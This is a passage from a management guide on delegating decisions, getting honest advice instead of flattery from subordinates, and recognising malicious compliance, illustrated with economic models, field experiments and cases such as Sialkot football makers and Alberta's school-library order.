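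The harm depends on how high the minimum is. Suppose the director wants ten shop managers to spend extra time training new staff. Seven would each do five hours unasked and three would do none, for a total of 35 hours. If she requires two hours, and the seven cut back to three hours each while the others do the required two, the total falls to 27. If she requires four hours and everyone does exactly that, it rises to 40. A low minimum can therefore produce less training than no minimum, while a higher one may make up for the lost goodwill.

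Later experiments weakened the case against minimum requirements. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with low and medium minimums three times, with 364 people in all. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones, and most of the hidden costs they found were small. Herz and Zihlmann cite work by Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic in which people reacted less badly to control that seemed legitimate, for example because it prevented theft. In another experiment, the reduction in effort disappeared when the minimum also applied to the leader. A spending limit won't necessarily make the director's managers work less, but she has good reason to explain its purpose and follow it herself.

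### When delegation discourages people

Some subordinates are worse off when their leader gives them a decision. In one version of Fehr and colleagues' game, the leader's favourite card gave the subordinate 35 points. Subordinates who received the decision earned 18.8 points on average, while those whose leader kept it earned 23.0. Those given the decision searched much harder than was worthwhile, using up more points than they gained by choosing. A manager who is already content with the director's choices may likewise see a new power to decide as extra work.

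Giving a decision to one person can also discourage a colleague. *Empowerment in Teams* (Orzach and Quist, 2022) uses the example of Apple in the early 2000s. Its designers had a reputation for being unusually powerful, although the chief executive, Steve Jobs, often rejected their work and once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. When engineers doubted that a design was feasible, executives told them to "figure it out". The designers could count on the engineers' help, although Jobs might still reject the design.

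In the model, each of two colleagues can judge only part of a project. Suppose a designer and an engineer are working on a product that is worth $1,000 to each of them if both succeed at their parts. If only one succeeds, it is worth $250 to him and nothing to the other. Succeeding with probability e costs each of them $625 × e². A leader who keeps the decision will go ahead if at least one of them has succeeded, except in the one case in twenty where she has her own reasons to refuse. Each then succeeds 44 per cent of the time.

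If she gives the decision to the designer, he will not go ahead when only the engineer has succeeded. The engineer therefore has less reason to work and does less, which leaves the designer with less to gain from his own work. The designer succeeds 38 per cent of the time and the engineer 31 per cent, both less often than when she decides. If the leader would refuse more than about 11 per cent of projects for her own reasons, however, delegation encourages the designer and he succeeds more often.

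A leader's involvement can even encourage a subordinate who works alone. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the leader's own search for ideas makes the subordinate's search less useful, but Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, consider a leader who tests his ideas instead. If she finds that a supplier can't deliver the goods for a sales promotion, he is glad to drop it and can work on his next idea with more confidence that it will succeed, so a leader who stays away is neglecting him. If she mostly rejects promotions that he would still want to run, closer attention discourages him and amounts to micromanaging. The Apple example illustrates these models but doesn't test them, and it comes from a company whose chief executive had exceptional taste and close contact with his designers.

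### Saying when the leader will step in

The director can make her promise easier to keep by announcing its limits in advance. She might tell her managers that leases of more than five years and any price that another region has to match need her approval, and that they will decide everything else. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a leader keep decisions that matter a great deal to her or on which she can't trust the subordinate, and delegate those that matter more to him. They note that companies have traditionally kept long-term investment, advertising and union bargaining at headquarters, while divisions often handle purchasing and manufacturing.

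She then has to leave the smaller decisions alone even when she knows of a slightly better option. Aghion and Tirole describe a leader who builds a reputation for overruling people only on important matters. This works best if she is patient and has many subordinates, because each of them can see how she treats the others. She would find it hard to keep up with a single manager whom she expects to leave next month.

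When a leader can reverse a decision, reviewing it afterwards helps her resist making small corrections. If a manager has to ask before choosing a site, she can replace his choice at no cost, and she may do so to save $100. If he signs the lease first and getting out of it would cost $6,000, she will step in only when his mistake would cost more than that. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this arrangement encourages more initiative than prior approval and gives her more control than if she could never reverse his decision. Choices that could do serious harm before she reviews them belong on her list of decisions to approve in advance.

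She should also be careful about calculating her own price for every product in the meantime, because she will then know what she would have charged each time, much like the leaders who saw the cards after delegating. She can still pass on facts that he needs.

When a leader overrules a manager, she should tell him and his colleagues which of her previously announced limits applied. If none did, they will reasonably conclude that she may overrule any of their decisions, and they will put less work into the next one.

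## Getting honest disagreement instead of agreement

A director who delegates most decisions to her managers still makes some herself, and for those she needs to hear what they know. A manager's advice turns vague when his goals differ from hers, as an earlier section explained. But even when he shares her goals, he may tell her what she already thinks if his pay or promotion depends on her opinion of him.

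### Why a leader who wants the truth gets agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traces the problem to subjective evaluation. If a leader has no objective measure of a subordinate's work and can compare his report only with her own view, she ends up rewarding him for agreeing with her, even if she wants the truth.

Suppose the hardware chain is about to sell a new kind of drill bit and has no past sales to go by. The director has estimated the right price from prices online, and the regional manager has estimated it by talking to builders. Each estimate is typically off by ten cents. Measured in units of ten cents, each has an error variance (average squared error) of 1. The manager has also picked up a hint of the director's estimate from her assistant. The hint typically differs from her actual estimate by 14 cents, which is a variance of 2.

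The director wants careful work, so she offers a bonus that shrinks with the squared gap between his report and her view. To maximise the bonus, he has to guess her view. His own estimate differs from hers because both contain errors, and the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 = 2. The hint also has a variance of 2, so the two are equally good guides to her view and he reports their average. If the builders point to $10.80 and the hint to $10.60, he reports $10.70. If she announces her view before he reports, he repeats it.

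| What he knows of her view | What he reports | Average squared gap from her view | Her error variance after his report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | His own estimate | 2 | 0.50 |
| A hint | Half his estimate, half the hint | 1 | 0.75 |
| Everything | Her view | 0 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that she understands what he is doing and makes the best use of his report. She still can't undo the damage in the middle row, because she doesn't know what the hint was. A director who looked only at the gap would think the manager in the bottom row was her best forecaster, although she learns nothing from him.

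A bigger bonus doesn't help much. Suppose studying the market costs the manager $300 worth of his time. If he doesn't study, he reports the hint, and the average squared gap is 2. Studying reduces it to 1, so he will study only if the bonus falls by at least $300 for each unit of squared gap. But any bonus, however small, makes him shade his report, because shading costs him nothing.

The bonus also rewards him for listening to gossip. If gossip gives him a second hint, as noisy as the first, and costs him $100, he will get it before he studies, since it reduces the gap from 2 to 1, just as studying would have. Studying would then reduce the gap only from 1 to two thirds, so the bonus has to be three times as steep to make studying worthwhile. The director pays for both the study and the gossip. His report gives his own evidence a weight of only one third, and her error variance is 0.83.

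Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. In the example, a manager on a flat salary has no reason to slant his report, though he may not study very hard. Suppose he is conscientious enough to do a hasty job and is typically off by 17 cents, which is a variance of 3. His honest report leaves the director with an error variance of 0.75, the same as the careful report of a yes-man with one hint, and she doesn't have to pay a bonus. In Prendergast's model, incentive pay does harm even when workers don't mind the risk it exposes them to, which is what economists usually worry about. The model also predicts that decisions will be more centralised than if workers had no wish to conform.

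### Whether a better contract solves it

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the conflict between effort and honesty comes from badly designed contracts. Under their "integrity contract", the worker makes the effort and reports truthfully, and the firm loses nothing.

The drill-bit example suggests how this could work. The director asks the manager for his own estimate and for what he has heard about her view, then bases his bonus on how close the average of the two figures is to what she really thinks. He can't earn more by misreporting either figure, and the bonus still rewards him for studying. She can then use his $10.80 estimate, and her error variance falls to 0.5.

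The manager could earn the same bonus by swapping the two figures, so he needs at least a slight preference for honesty. He also has to admit that he has been talking to the director's assistant. The director must know how accurate each source is to weight them properly, and she mustn't misstate her own view afterwards to save on the bonus. These conditions are hard to meet in a conversation about drill bits, but it is easy to ask a manager to separate what he found from what he thinks the director believes, and doing so may help even without a bonus.

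Many leaders seem to make the problem worse by saying what they think at the start. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about Prendergast's model, calls this puzzling, because a leader who has revealed her view can no longer use it to reward effort. It suggests that leaders may want to display their dominance, or that they answer to leaders of their own. If a chief executive judges a director partly by whether her managers agree with her, the director gains by telling them her view. She would also want to appear to welcome dissent. The post offers no evidence for either explanation. If the second is right, advice to "encourage debate" fails in middle management unless the people above change how they judge.

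### Recommending what looks good

A subordinate may also distort his advice because he needs the leader's approval. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who agrees with the leader about which project is best but places less value than she does on doing nothing.

Suppose a regional manager recommends a site for a new shop to his director. Site A is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $7,000, and site B is equally likely to be worth $4,000 or $6,000. Only he knows the true values. The director could keep the money instead, which is worth $5,200 to her and nothing to him.

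If he always recommended the better site, he would recommend A only when it was worth $7,000, and she would accept. He would recommend B only when A was worth $1,000. B would then be worth $5,000 on average, so she would refuse. To make B acceptable, he has to recommend it less often when it is worth only $4,000. In the outcome Che and colleagues describe, when A is worth $1,000 and B is worth $4,000, he recommends A one time in three, even though he knows it is worse for both of them. She always approves A and approves B one time in four.

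Unlike the yes-man, who guesses at her private opinion, he responds to facts they both know, which make recommending A more impressive than recommending B. The more impressive option can be worse on average, as it is here, where A is worth $4,000 on average and B $5,000.

The director gains $5,750 on average from this advice. If she let him choose the site, he would always pick the better one and she would gain $6,000. Che and colleagues prove that handing over the decision is better than asking for advice whenever the advice involves this kind of pandering. Unlike a yes-man, who needs to be judged differently, a manager who keeps proposing the fashionable option may therefore need more freedom.

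### Reward, flattery, fear and conviction

A manager who gives the same figure as the director may want a bonus, want her to like him, be afraid of her, or believe the figure. If he wants the bonus, his agreement should fade once his pay no longer depends on her opinion. If he wants to be liked, he will also agree with her about things unrelated to his job. If he is afraid, he may leave out bad news without praising anything. If he believes the figure, he will also give it to a colleague over lunch.

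A manager may honestly move closer to her view after hearing it. In the drill-bit example, her estimate is as accurate as his, so an honest manager who hears it should move halfway towards it. If managers regularly move all the way, she has reason to suspect that they are not just learning from her estimate.

Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, used a laboratory experiment to separate strategic agreement from sincere agreement. Three workers did a task, and a manager then gave one of them a high payment and the other two a low one. Everyone had stated opinions on artistic taste and public policy, which had no bearing on the task. In one version, workers could change their stated opinions after learning the manager's, and a majority did. In another version, the payments were random, so nobody could gain by agreeing. Some workers still moved towards the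 manager's opinion, but much less, which suggests that most of the conformity in the first version was strategic.

Workers who had done badly at the task changed their opinions of the paintings more, and those who held an opinion strongly changed it less. Agreeing with the manager made sense, because most managers rewarded good performance but a significant proportion also favoured people who agreed with them. However, a worker loses little by giving up his view of a painting, and he might be less willing to misreport a fact that the manager needs.

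Shared wishful thinking is harder to detect, because nobody is pretending. In the model in Bénabou's *Groupthink*, people choose how to interpret bad news, and denial spreads when one person's denial makes things worse for the others. If the director ignores signs that a new shop is failing, the shop manager's prospects get worse and the truth becomes more painful for him to face, so he ignores the signs too. Changing his bonus would not make him report the problem, because he has persuaded himself that it doesn't exist.

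### Flattered chief executives

*Set Up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) is the largest study of what agreement does to leaders. It surveyed chief executives of American companies with sales above $100 million, using answers from 451 of them, and also drew on responses from 3,135 managers and directors who dealt with these executives. On average, these colleagues admitted that in the past year they had exaggerated a compliment about the chief executive's strategic insight 3.6 times and expressed agreement they didn't fully feel 3.3 times. One manager recalled praising a chief executive for bringing his company through a difficult period, but not mentioning that the whole industry was recovering.

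Park et al. measured overconfidence by how far chief executives' ratings of their own judgement exceeded their colleagues' ratings of it. Chief executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.24. Overconfident chief executives were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. Performance then tended to stay low, and they were more likely to lose their jobs.

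The correlation of 0.24 is modest, with flattery accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in overconfidence. The study was not an experiment, and vain people may attract flattery, though the results held when the researchers controlled for a measure of narcissism and, for 313 of the executives, for how overconfident they had been the year before. Most of the flattery came from people at other companies, so the study is weaker evidence about flattery from a chief executive's own subordinates than its subject suggests.

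Flattered chief executives heard about poor results, competitors and problems in carrying out the strategy about as often as other chief executives did. The harm seems to have come from how they interpreted the news. A director who receives honest monthly figures can therefore still go wrong if her managers keep telling her that the strategy is excellent and the market is to blame. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which people easily recognised flattery aimed at others but were less suspicious of flattery aimed at themselves.

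### Workers who talked owners out of a better tool

In Sialkot, a city in Pakistan whose factories make about 30 million footballs a year, workers misled their employers by disparaging a useful new tool. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*) had invented a better die, the metal tool that cutters press into artificial leather to make a ball's pentagons. It fitted more pentagons onto each sheet and cut total costs by about 1 per cent, in an industry with average profit margins of 8 per cent. The researchers gave it to 35 firms in May 2012, but fifteen months later only five had made more than 1,000 balls with it.

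More than 90 per cent of firms paid cutters purely by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least at first, so they would have lost pay while the owner saved on materials. When asked why they weren't using the die, owners most often cited resistance from employees. Among owners who had consulted their head cutter, all three whose cutter recommended the die adopted it, and four of the six whose cutter advised against it did not.

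The researchers then randomly divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups and reminded both of the die's benefits. In one group, they also explained the conflict of interest to each owner and offered one cutter and one printer per firm about a month's earnings each for showing the owner that they could use the new die well. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 firms offered the bonus had adopted it, and none of the others had. Across all 31 firms, the offer raised the chance of adoption by 32 percentage points in the short run and 27 about a year later.

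The sample is small, at 31 firms, and the estimate for the later period is less certain. The payments may also have helped by covering the costs of switching, though an owner who believed in the die would hardly have needed the money, since the researchers spent about $320 per firm and the typical firm could save $413 a month. The researchers also can't fully separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of explaining the conflict to the owner.

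The cutters did not oppose all new tools. In the 1990s, firms introduced a die that made cutting faster, and 23 of 24 owners remembered no resistance to it. Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* quotes Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, as saying that to get the truth from workers about new technologies, a company may need to make sure that "workers share in the benefits".

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, objects to Prendergast's argument that firms run on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in governments, which don't face that pressure. The Sialkot football makers sold nearly all their output in competitive export markets, yet most of them went without a profitable tool for over a year because of what their workers told them. Competition can remove only firms that do worse than their rivals, so it does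 little when the rivals pay their workers in the same way. Block may still be right that the problem is worse in government, but he does not measure how much worse.

### What research on speaking up adds

Psychologists use the term "voice" for employees telling their superiors about ideas and problems, and they distinguish suggestions for improvement from warnings that something is wrong. In pooled studies, people who make suggestions tend to perform better in their jobs than others, while people who give warnings tend to perform worse. This may be because poor performers have more to complain about, or because leaders mark down people who bring bad news. If leaders do mark them down, a manager has good reason to keep quiet about a failing shop.

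SIOP's *The Bridge*, a research review for practitioners from a society of workplace psychologists, reports that hostile supervisors discourage people from speaking up. Trust and psychological safety (the belief that one can take a risk in front of colleagues without being punished) make speaking up easier because it seems less dangerous.

People can speak up often and still keep silent about some things. A manager may offer plenty of ideas about window displays while saying nothing about the director's pricing, so the director can't tell from the number of suggestions whether anyone is holding back. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) combined 84 studies covering 34,975 people and found that burnout was more closely related to keeping silent than to speaking up less. Lainidi and colleagues conclude that reducing silence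 would do more to reduce burnout than encouraging voice, but the link alone doesn't show which causes the other.

### Testing the remedies

The usual advice to a leader is to speak last. In the drill-bit example, the variance of the leader's error is 0.5 if the manager knows nothing about her view and 1 if she announces it first. She can still tell her managers what she wants the price to achieve and any facts they lack, as long as she doesn't reveal her own estimate. But managers also pick up hints from assistants and past decisions, and in the example one hint halved the value of the manager's report.

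Robin and colleagues' experiment partly tests what happens when a manager speaks last. In a third version of the game, workers could not change their opinions after learning the manager's. This prevented strategic agreement, but managers showed even more favour to the people who agreed with them, presumably because they knew the agreement was genuine. A director who speaks last therefore gets more honest reports, but she may still promote the people whose reports she likes.

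The director can also have her managers write their reports independently, so that she doesn't hear one opinion several times, as in the earlier example of the nine managers. She can then pay each manager for matching a colleague's report that he hasn't seen. If he knows nothing about what the colleague will write, his own estimate is his best guess, so he has a reason to study and to be honest. The scheme breaks down if the two managers talk beforehand or both write down the chain's usual price. Overcoming Bias points out that it also means giving up some of the benefits of teamwork.

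This payment scheme is only a theoretical suggestion, but there is some evidence for a related measure. When Robin and colleagues charged workers for changing their stated opinions, fewer did so. The director can also discourage such changes by asking for a dated written estimate before any meeting, so that a manager who later changes his mind has to explain why.

If the director scores reports against what eventually happens, she doesn't have to use her own view as the standard. In the example, suppose the right price becomes known after a year and the manager's bonus depends on how close he came to it. He would then have a reason to use whatever she knows, but none to seek her approval. If she told him her view, he would report the average of her estimate and his own, which is the best anyone can do with the two. Her error variance would be 0.5 even though she had spoken first.

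In separate tests, Robin and colleagues made the measure of workers' performance more accurate and tied the manager's pay to what the workers produced. Both changes led managers to give more weight to performance, but neither stopped them from favouring people who agreed with them. Tying the manager's pay to results also did not reduce the workers' attempts to please the manager. The experiment lasted a single session, whereas a real leader may wait years for a result, and by then the manager may have changed jobs.

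Another remedy is to assign people to argue opposite sides. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why two partisan investigators can be easier to motivate than one neutral one. Suppose a director can reward people only according to what she decides. One search looks for evidence for raising a price, another looks for evidence for cutting it, and each succeeds half the time. If both succeed or both fail, she leaves the price alone. If one manager gets a bonus whenever the price changes, he has a 50 per cent chance of earning it by making one search. His chance is the same if he makes both, because exactly one succeeds half the time, so he has no reason to make the second search.

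If a leader appoints one manager to look for reasons to raise the price and another to look for reasons to cut it, and pays each a bonus when the price moves his way, searching gives each a 25 per cent chance of a bonus. If a search costs $100, a $400 bonus is just enough to make both search. She should expect each to hide evidence that helps the other side, but the other manager has a reason to find it.

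This argument is theoretical, and it concerns people who gain when their side wins. A devil's advocate appointed for one meeting usually gains nothing by winning. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared such role-players with real dissenters in laboratory groups and found that the real dissenters stimulated more original thinking. A leader may therefore benefit more from appointing a manager who truly disagrees than from assigning the part to someone who doesn't.

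The most common advice is to protect dissenters, and the evidence for it comes largely from surveys that link safer workplaces with more speaking up. Good leaders may produce both, so the surveys don't show how much more a director would hear if she promised not to punish anyone for disagreeing. The promise also doesn't remove any reward for agreement. If his bonus depends on matching her figure, a manager who feels perfectly safe will still report $10.70 when he believes the right number is $10.80.

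The bonus that Atkin and colleagues tested has the strongest evidence, because they assigned it at random among working firms. It changed what workers stood to gain from telling the truth, and it required them to demonstrate the die to the owner, who could see the result himself. Similarly, when a new stock system threatens her shop managers' overtime, the director could guarantee their earnings for the first few months and ask two of them to run the system while she watches.

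## Recognising and preventing obedience that defeats the order

A regional manager who loses an argument with his director can still do exactly what she tells him. For example, she might order every shop to match its nearest rival's price each Monday, overruling his objection that rivals sometimes sell below cost. A month later, the rival in his town holds a closing-down sale and sells drill bits for $5 a set. The chain pays its supplier $7 a set, but he matches the $5 price, sells 400 sets and loses the chain $800.

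Matching the sale price was malicious compliance if the manager followed the order to the letter knowing that this would defeat its purpose. The director wanted to stop regular customers drifting to a rival, and they can't drift to a shop that is about to close. If the manager had believed that she wanted to beat the sale at any cost, he would only have been mistaken. Despite the name, malicious compliance doesn't require a wish to do harm. A manager who matches the price because he is afraid to break a rule also fits the definition, but the director has to treat him differently from one who is taking revenge.

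### Why it works

No order covers every case. The director didn't think of closing-down sales, and if she had, she would still have missed other cases, such as a rival putting the wrong price on a shelf. These gaps rarely matter, because managers use their own judgement to fill them. Organisations depend on a great deal of this judgement, which nobody has ordered or paid for, and a subordinate can withdraw it without breaking a rule.

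The manager is also hard to punish, because the director would have to reprimand him for following her order after he had warned her against it. She can't see his motive either. Suppose 20 managers face the same kind of sale. One bears a grudge and matches the price to hurt the chain, while six match it because they misread the order or are afraid to depart from it. If she treats every match as sabotage, she will be wrong about six of the seven managers who matched the price.

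Employees work to rule when they withdraw their judgement together as a protest. Pilots at American Airlines did this in 2012, while the company was in bankruptcy and trying to cut its labour costs. *Uncivil Obedience* (Bulman-Pozen and Pozen, 2015) describes how, after pay talks failed, the pilots began to report every fault that the rules technically required them to report. In one pilot's account, some aircraft systems don't start in the right sequence in the morning, and switching them off and on again fixes the problem. Pilots had no authority to do this, but they used to do it anyway so that the flight could leave on time. During the protest, they logged the fault and accepted the delay.

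According to US government figures, only about six in ten of the airline's flights arrived on time that September, compared with more than eight in ten for the industry. The maintenance log may not explain the whole gap. The company also complained that more pilots were calling in sick, while the union denied organising a slowdown and pointed to the age of the aircraft. But the episode shows that the airline's timetable had depended on pilots ignoring one of its rules. Managers who discover this should ask whether the rule is too strict or the usual practice is unsafe, since passengers might well prefer a delay to an unsafe flight.

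Working to rule carries some risk for employees too. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen cite a case in which electrical workers followed every safety rule, arrived precisely on time and did "exactly and only what they were told". Their employer, an Illinois utility, locked them out, and in 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the lockout was lawful. The company didn't have to prove that any one worker had broken a rule.

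### Obedience as protest

In April 1993 a group of Californian motorists protested against the 55 mph speed limit by driving at 55. They held up traffic and infuriated other drivers, but a highway patrol spokesman admitted that "there's not much we can do to them".

Bulman-Pozen and Pozen call this uncivil obedience, the mirror image of civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law to show that it is wrong. To qualify, an act must be deliberate, legal and based on sincere conviction, and it must communicate criticism of a law or policy with the aim of changing it. It must also draw attention to its own legality while departing from how people expect others to follow the rule. One driver keeping to a 55 mph speed limit would not qualify, because nobody would recognise it as a protest.

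Much malicious compliance fails this test too. A manager who quietly matches the sale price to get back at the director is neither criticising anything publicly nor seeking reform. Employees who work to rule purely for money don't qualify either, though they do if they also object to how management treats its workforce. The distinction helps a leader because open protesters usually want her to know which policy they object to, whereas someone taking private revenge would prefer her not to notice.

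Private law, which covers contracts between people and companies, has stronger defences against the tactic than public law, especially in civil-law countries. Courts there can refuse to protect someone who uses a legal right only to harm another person. A company could similarly add a general duty to serve the purpose of its rules. But managers would then have to guess how the director will judge them afterwards, which would worry the nervous ones more.

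### Four managers who match the same price

Suppose the director finds that four of her managers have each matched the prices at a closing-down sale and lost $800. The sales records look identical, but each man had a different reason for matching the prices.

One subordinate is angry because his manager took the cost of replacing faulty drills out of his bonus. He saw the sale as a chance to make her regret the price-matching order. Rewriting the order won't help much, because he will look for another one he can obey in a way she will regret.

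Another manager is new and thinks the director never wants a rival to undersell her. He follows the order literally out of honest misunderstanding, not malice. A five-minute conversation about the purpose of price matching may be all he needs.

A third manager understood the purpose but was afraid of blame. He was 90 per cent sure the director would want him to ignore the sale. If he matched it, the chain would lose $800, but nobody would blame him for obeying. If he ignored it and was wrong, he expected a reprimand that he would have paid $500 to avoid. Ignoring the sale therefore had an expected cost to him of $50 and no benefit. Explaining the purpose again won't change this calculation. The director has to back managers who depart from a rule for good reasons, even when their decisions turn out badly.

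Leaders often create this fear by threatening people for doing too little and saying nothing about doing too much. In January 2025 the US Air Force was carrying out President Trump's orders to end diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. It held back a unit of basic training that contained such material, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Truth About Air Force Basic, Tuskegee Airmen, and Trump's DEI Order*. That unit also included videos about the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black pilots of the Second World War, and about women who flew military aircraft. Senator Katie Britt accused the Air Force of malicious compliance.

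The chief of staff replied in *CSAF Statement on Faithfully Implementing Executive Orders* (Allvin, 2025) that nobody had removed the history from the course and that the service was carrying out the orders faithfully. He also promised "no slow-rolling, no foot-dragging" and said he would hold people accountable for "less-than-full compliance". No public record shows why staff held back the whole unit, but an officer who hears only that warning has good reason to withdraw too much material.

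The fourth manager earns a bonus of $1 for every set of drill bits he sells. He sold 400 sets at $5 each, which earned him $400. He neither resents nor fears the director, and he will stop selling at that price once the bonus ends.

### Rewarding the part that can be counted

*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, collects cases like this. One compares American soldiers in two wars, most of whom wanted to go home. In the Second World War they could do so only when the war was won, so they had a reason to win it. In Vietnam they went home when their tour of duty ended, whatever the state of the war, so their best plan was to stay alive until then. Kerr's examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

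The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the theory in 1991 for a subordinate with several tasks, only some of which the leader can measure. Suppose a shop manager divides his spare hours between selling, which the director can measure, and training new staff, which she can't. Spending x hours a week on either task is worth 100x − 4x² dollars to the chain, so each extra hour is worth a little less than the one before. On a fixed salary, he is willing to work 10 hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he follows the director's wishes. If she offers a bonus for sales, he works 12 hours and spends them all on selling.

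| How she pays him | Hours selling | Hours training | Value of selling | Value of training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 5 | 5 | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| Bonus for sales | 12 | 0 | $624 | $0 | $624 |

The number the director sees rises by 56 per cent, while the total falls by 22 per cent before deducting the bonus. Because the employee was indifferent between the tasks, even a small bonus would have drawn him away from training. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a leader may do best to pay a fixed salary even when she could measure part of the work accurately.

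This argument depends on people doing a fair amount of work without a bonus. If the manager would work only three hours on a salary, split evenly between sales and training, the total would be $282, and it would probably be right to pay for sales and give up on training. Another option is to split the tasks into separate jobs, paying one person by results to sell and another a salary to train the staff.

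Subordinates may also report that they have carried out an order when they haven't. *Lying to Ourselves*, a 2015 study by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, describes officers who had more mandatory tasks than time to do them. Wong had earlier counted 297 days' worth of required activities for company commanders to fit into 256 available training days. Officers therefore certified work that their units had not done, and many had stopped thinking of this as lying.

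Such a unit looks as obedient as any other to a leader reading the reports. Closer inspection would catch some of the false entries, but the unit would still be 41 days short. The leader has to shorten the list of requirements, or at least rank them so that officers know which to drop.

### The accusation against Edmonton's school board

In July 2025 Demetrios Nicolaides, the education minister of the Canadian province of Alberta, ordered schools to remove library materials with explicit sexual content. CTV News' *Alberta pauses ban on school library books with sexual content* traces the policy to four graphic novels with illustrations of sexual acts. But his order, the Government of Alberta's *Standards for the Selection, Availability, and Access of School Library Materials* (2025), also covered text, because it banned any "detailed and clear depiction of a sexual act" and its definition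 of a depiction began with "a written passage".

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association warned that this wording would catch Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and George Orwell's *1984*. Nicolaides called the claim false, although he had conceded at a press conference that the order left "some grey areas". The association's reply of 14 August, *Book Banning in Alberta's School Libraries* (2025), pointed out that school boards must follow ministerial orders, not what a minister tells reporters. If he meant something narrower, he should amend the order.

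Two weeks later someone leaked the list of books that Edmonton's public school board planned to remove. According to Cruz Radio's *Alberta rewrites school library rules after uproar over banned books*, the list had 226 titles, including *The Handmaid's Tale*, *Brave New World* and *Jaws*. The radio station CKOM reported that Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, called the list "vicious compliance". She said the government had never intended to target such books and that the board should have used better judgement.

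In Kusiek (2025), *Board Chair statement on books removed from school libraries*, the board's chair replied that staff had spent the summer making sure they listed only books that directly met the criteria, and that anyone unhappy with the criteria should contact the minister. In a further statement, Kusiek (2025), *Board Chair statement on updated school library resource standards*, she said the board had drawn up the list in good faith.

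The board disliked the policy. Its trustees had publicly objected in May, before the order existed, in a joint statement with Calgary's trustees (Calgary Board of Education, *Statement from the Board of Trustees on Library Materials*, 2025). But a leader should want subordinates who object openly and then obey, so the objection is weak evidence of malice. The trustees also knew that they were removing what Kusiek called "several excellent books", and the minister had said publicly that he didn't mean the classics. But if they had relied on his remarks and left a book with an explicit passage on the shelves, they would have broken a binding order. Their behaviour is consistent with both sabotage and caution, and neither side has published anything that shows which it was.

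The government's response suggests that the wording was the main problem. In September it replaced the order with one that covers only explicit images, to make its intent "clear and achievable" (Government of Alberta, *School library standards engagement*). Nicolaides told journalists that images had been the main concern from the start (Farrell, 2025, *Alberta bans sexual images in school library books under revised order*). If so, he could have avoided the dispute by leaving out three words, which the civil liberties association had pointed out to him in time. The revised policy also requires boards to send the minister a list of the books they intend to remove, and to do so more than two months before the deadline. He can now correct a misreading, whatever its motive, before any books are removed.

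### What is known about causes and scale

Nobody has a good estimate of how common malicious compliance is. A successful case looks like ordinary obedience, and the few surveys on the subject measure attitudes more than behaviour.

Reed (2026), in *Following Orders, Forsaking Ethics*, surveyed 279 American workers and found almost no link between abusive supervision and malicious compliance (correlation 0.06). The margin of error, −0.06 to 0.17, makes a strong link unlikely in this group. But most of these workers reported little or no abuse, so the survey is weak evidence about very hostile workplaces. It also asked how acceptable people found malicious compliance, such as following a task without any modification to get a disliked supervisor into trouble, and people may approve of this without ever doing it.

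Workers who readily excuse wrongdoing found malicious compliance somewhat more acceptable, but the correlation of 0.17 explains only about 3 per cent of the variation. Part of the correlation may come from overlapping questions, since one item in the measure of excuses is about people who just did what an authority figure told them. Workers who believed in obeying managers without question found malicious compliance slightly less acceptable, so it doesn't seem to be unquestioning obedience taken too far. Reed also cites a 2018 study by Scanlan in which unfair procedures predicted malicious compliance.

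Morrison (2024), in *Malicious Compliance*, analysed people's accounts of their own malicious compliance on an online forum and found that many involved injustice or disrespect at work. In a separate survey of 352 people, more vengeful respondents were more inclined to malicious compliance, and most respondents preferred it to five other forms of revenge. People who post such accounts naturally present themselves as the injured party. Still, both studies suggest that a sense of unfair treatment matters, and it is easy to believe that people prefer a form of revenge that is hard to punish.

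Evidence is stronger for a related reaction, withdrawn effort. In 2006 the economist Alexandre Mas published a study of New Jersey police pay disputes, in which an arbitrator chose either the union's final offer or the employer's. In the months after police lost, arrest rates and average sentence lengths fell and reported crime rose, relative to places where police had won. The declines were larger the further the award fell below the union's request. The study shows that a grievance over pay can reduce the work of people whose effort is hard to observe. It isn't evidence of malicious compliance, because Mas measured outcomes, which don't show whether officers were following any rule to the letter.

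### Finding the reason and choosing the remedy

The director should first reread her own order. If a stranger following it would also have matched the closing-down sale, she has to correct the wording, whatever she learns about the manager. She can then ask him what he thought the order was for and what he would have done without it.

| What she finds | Likely reason | What to change |
|---|---|---|
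| He can't explain the purpose | Honest literalism | Explain it and give an example of an exception |
| He can explain it, and colleagues got into trouble for using their judgement | Fear of blame | Back reasonable departures from the rule |
| He gained from the result | Gaming a measure | Reduce the bonus, or reward the neglected work too |
| He follows rules literally only where it hurts her, and began after a dispute | Sabotage | Deal with the dispute |
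| The records don't match what happened | False reporting | Cut requirements that people can't meet |

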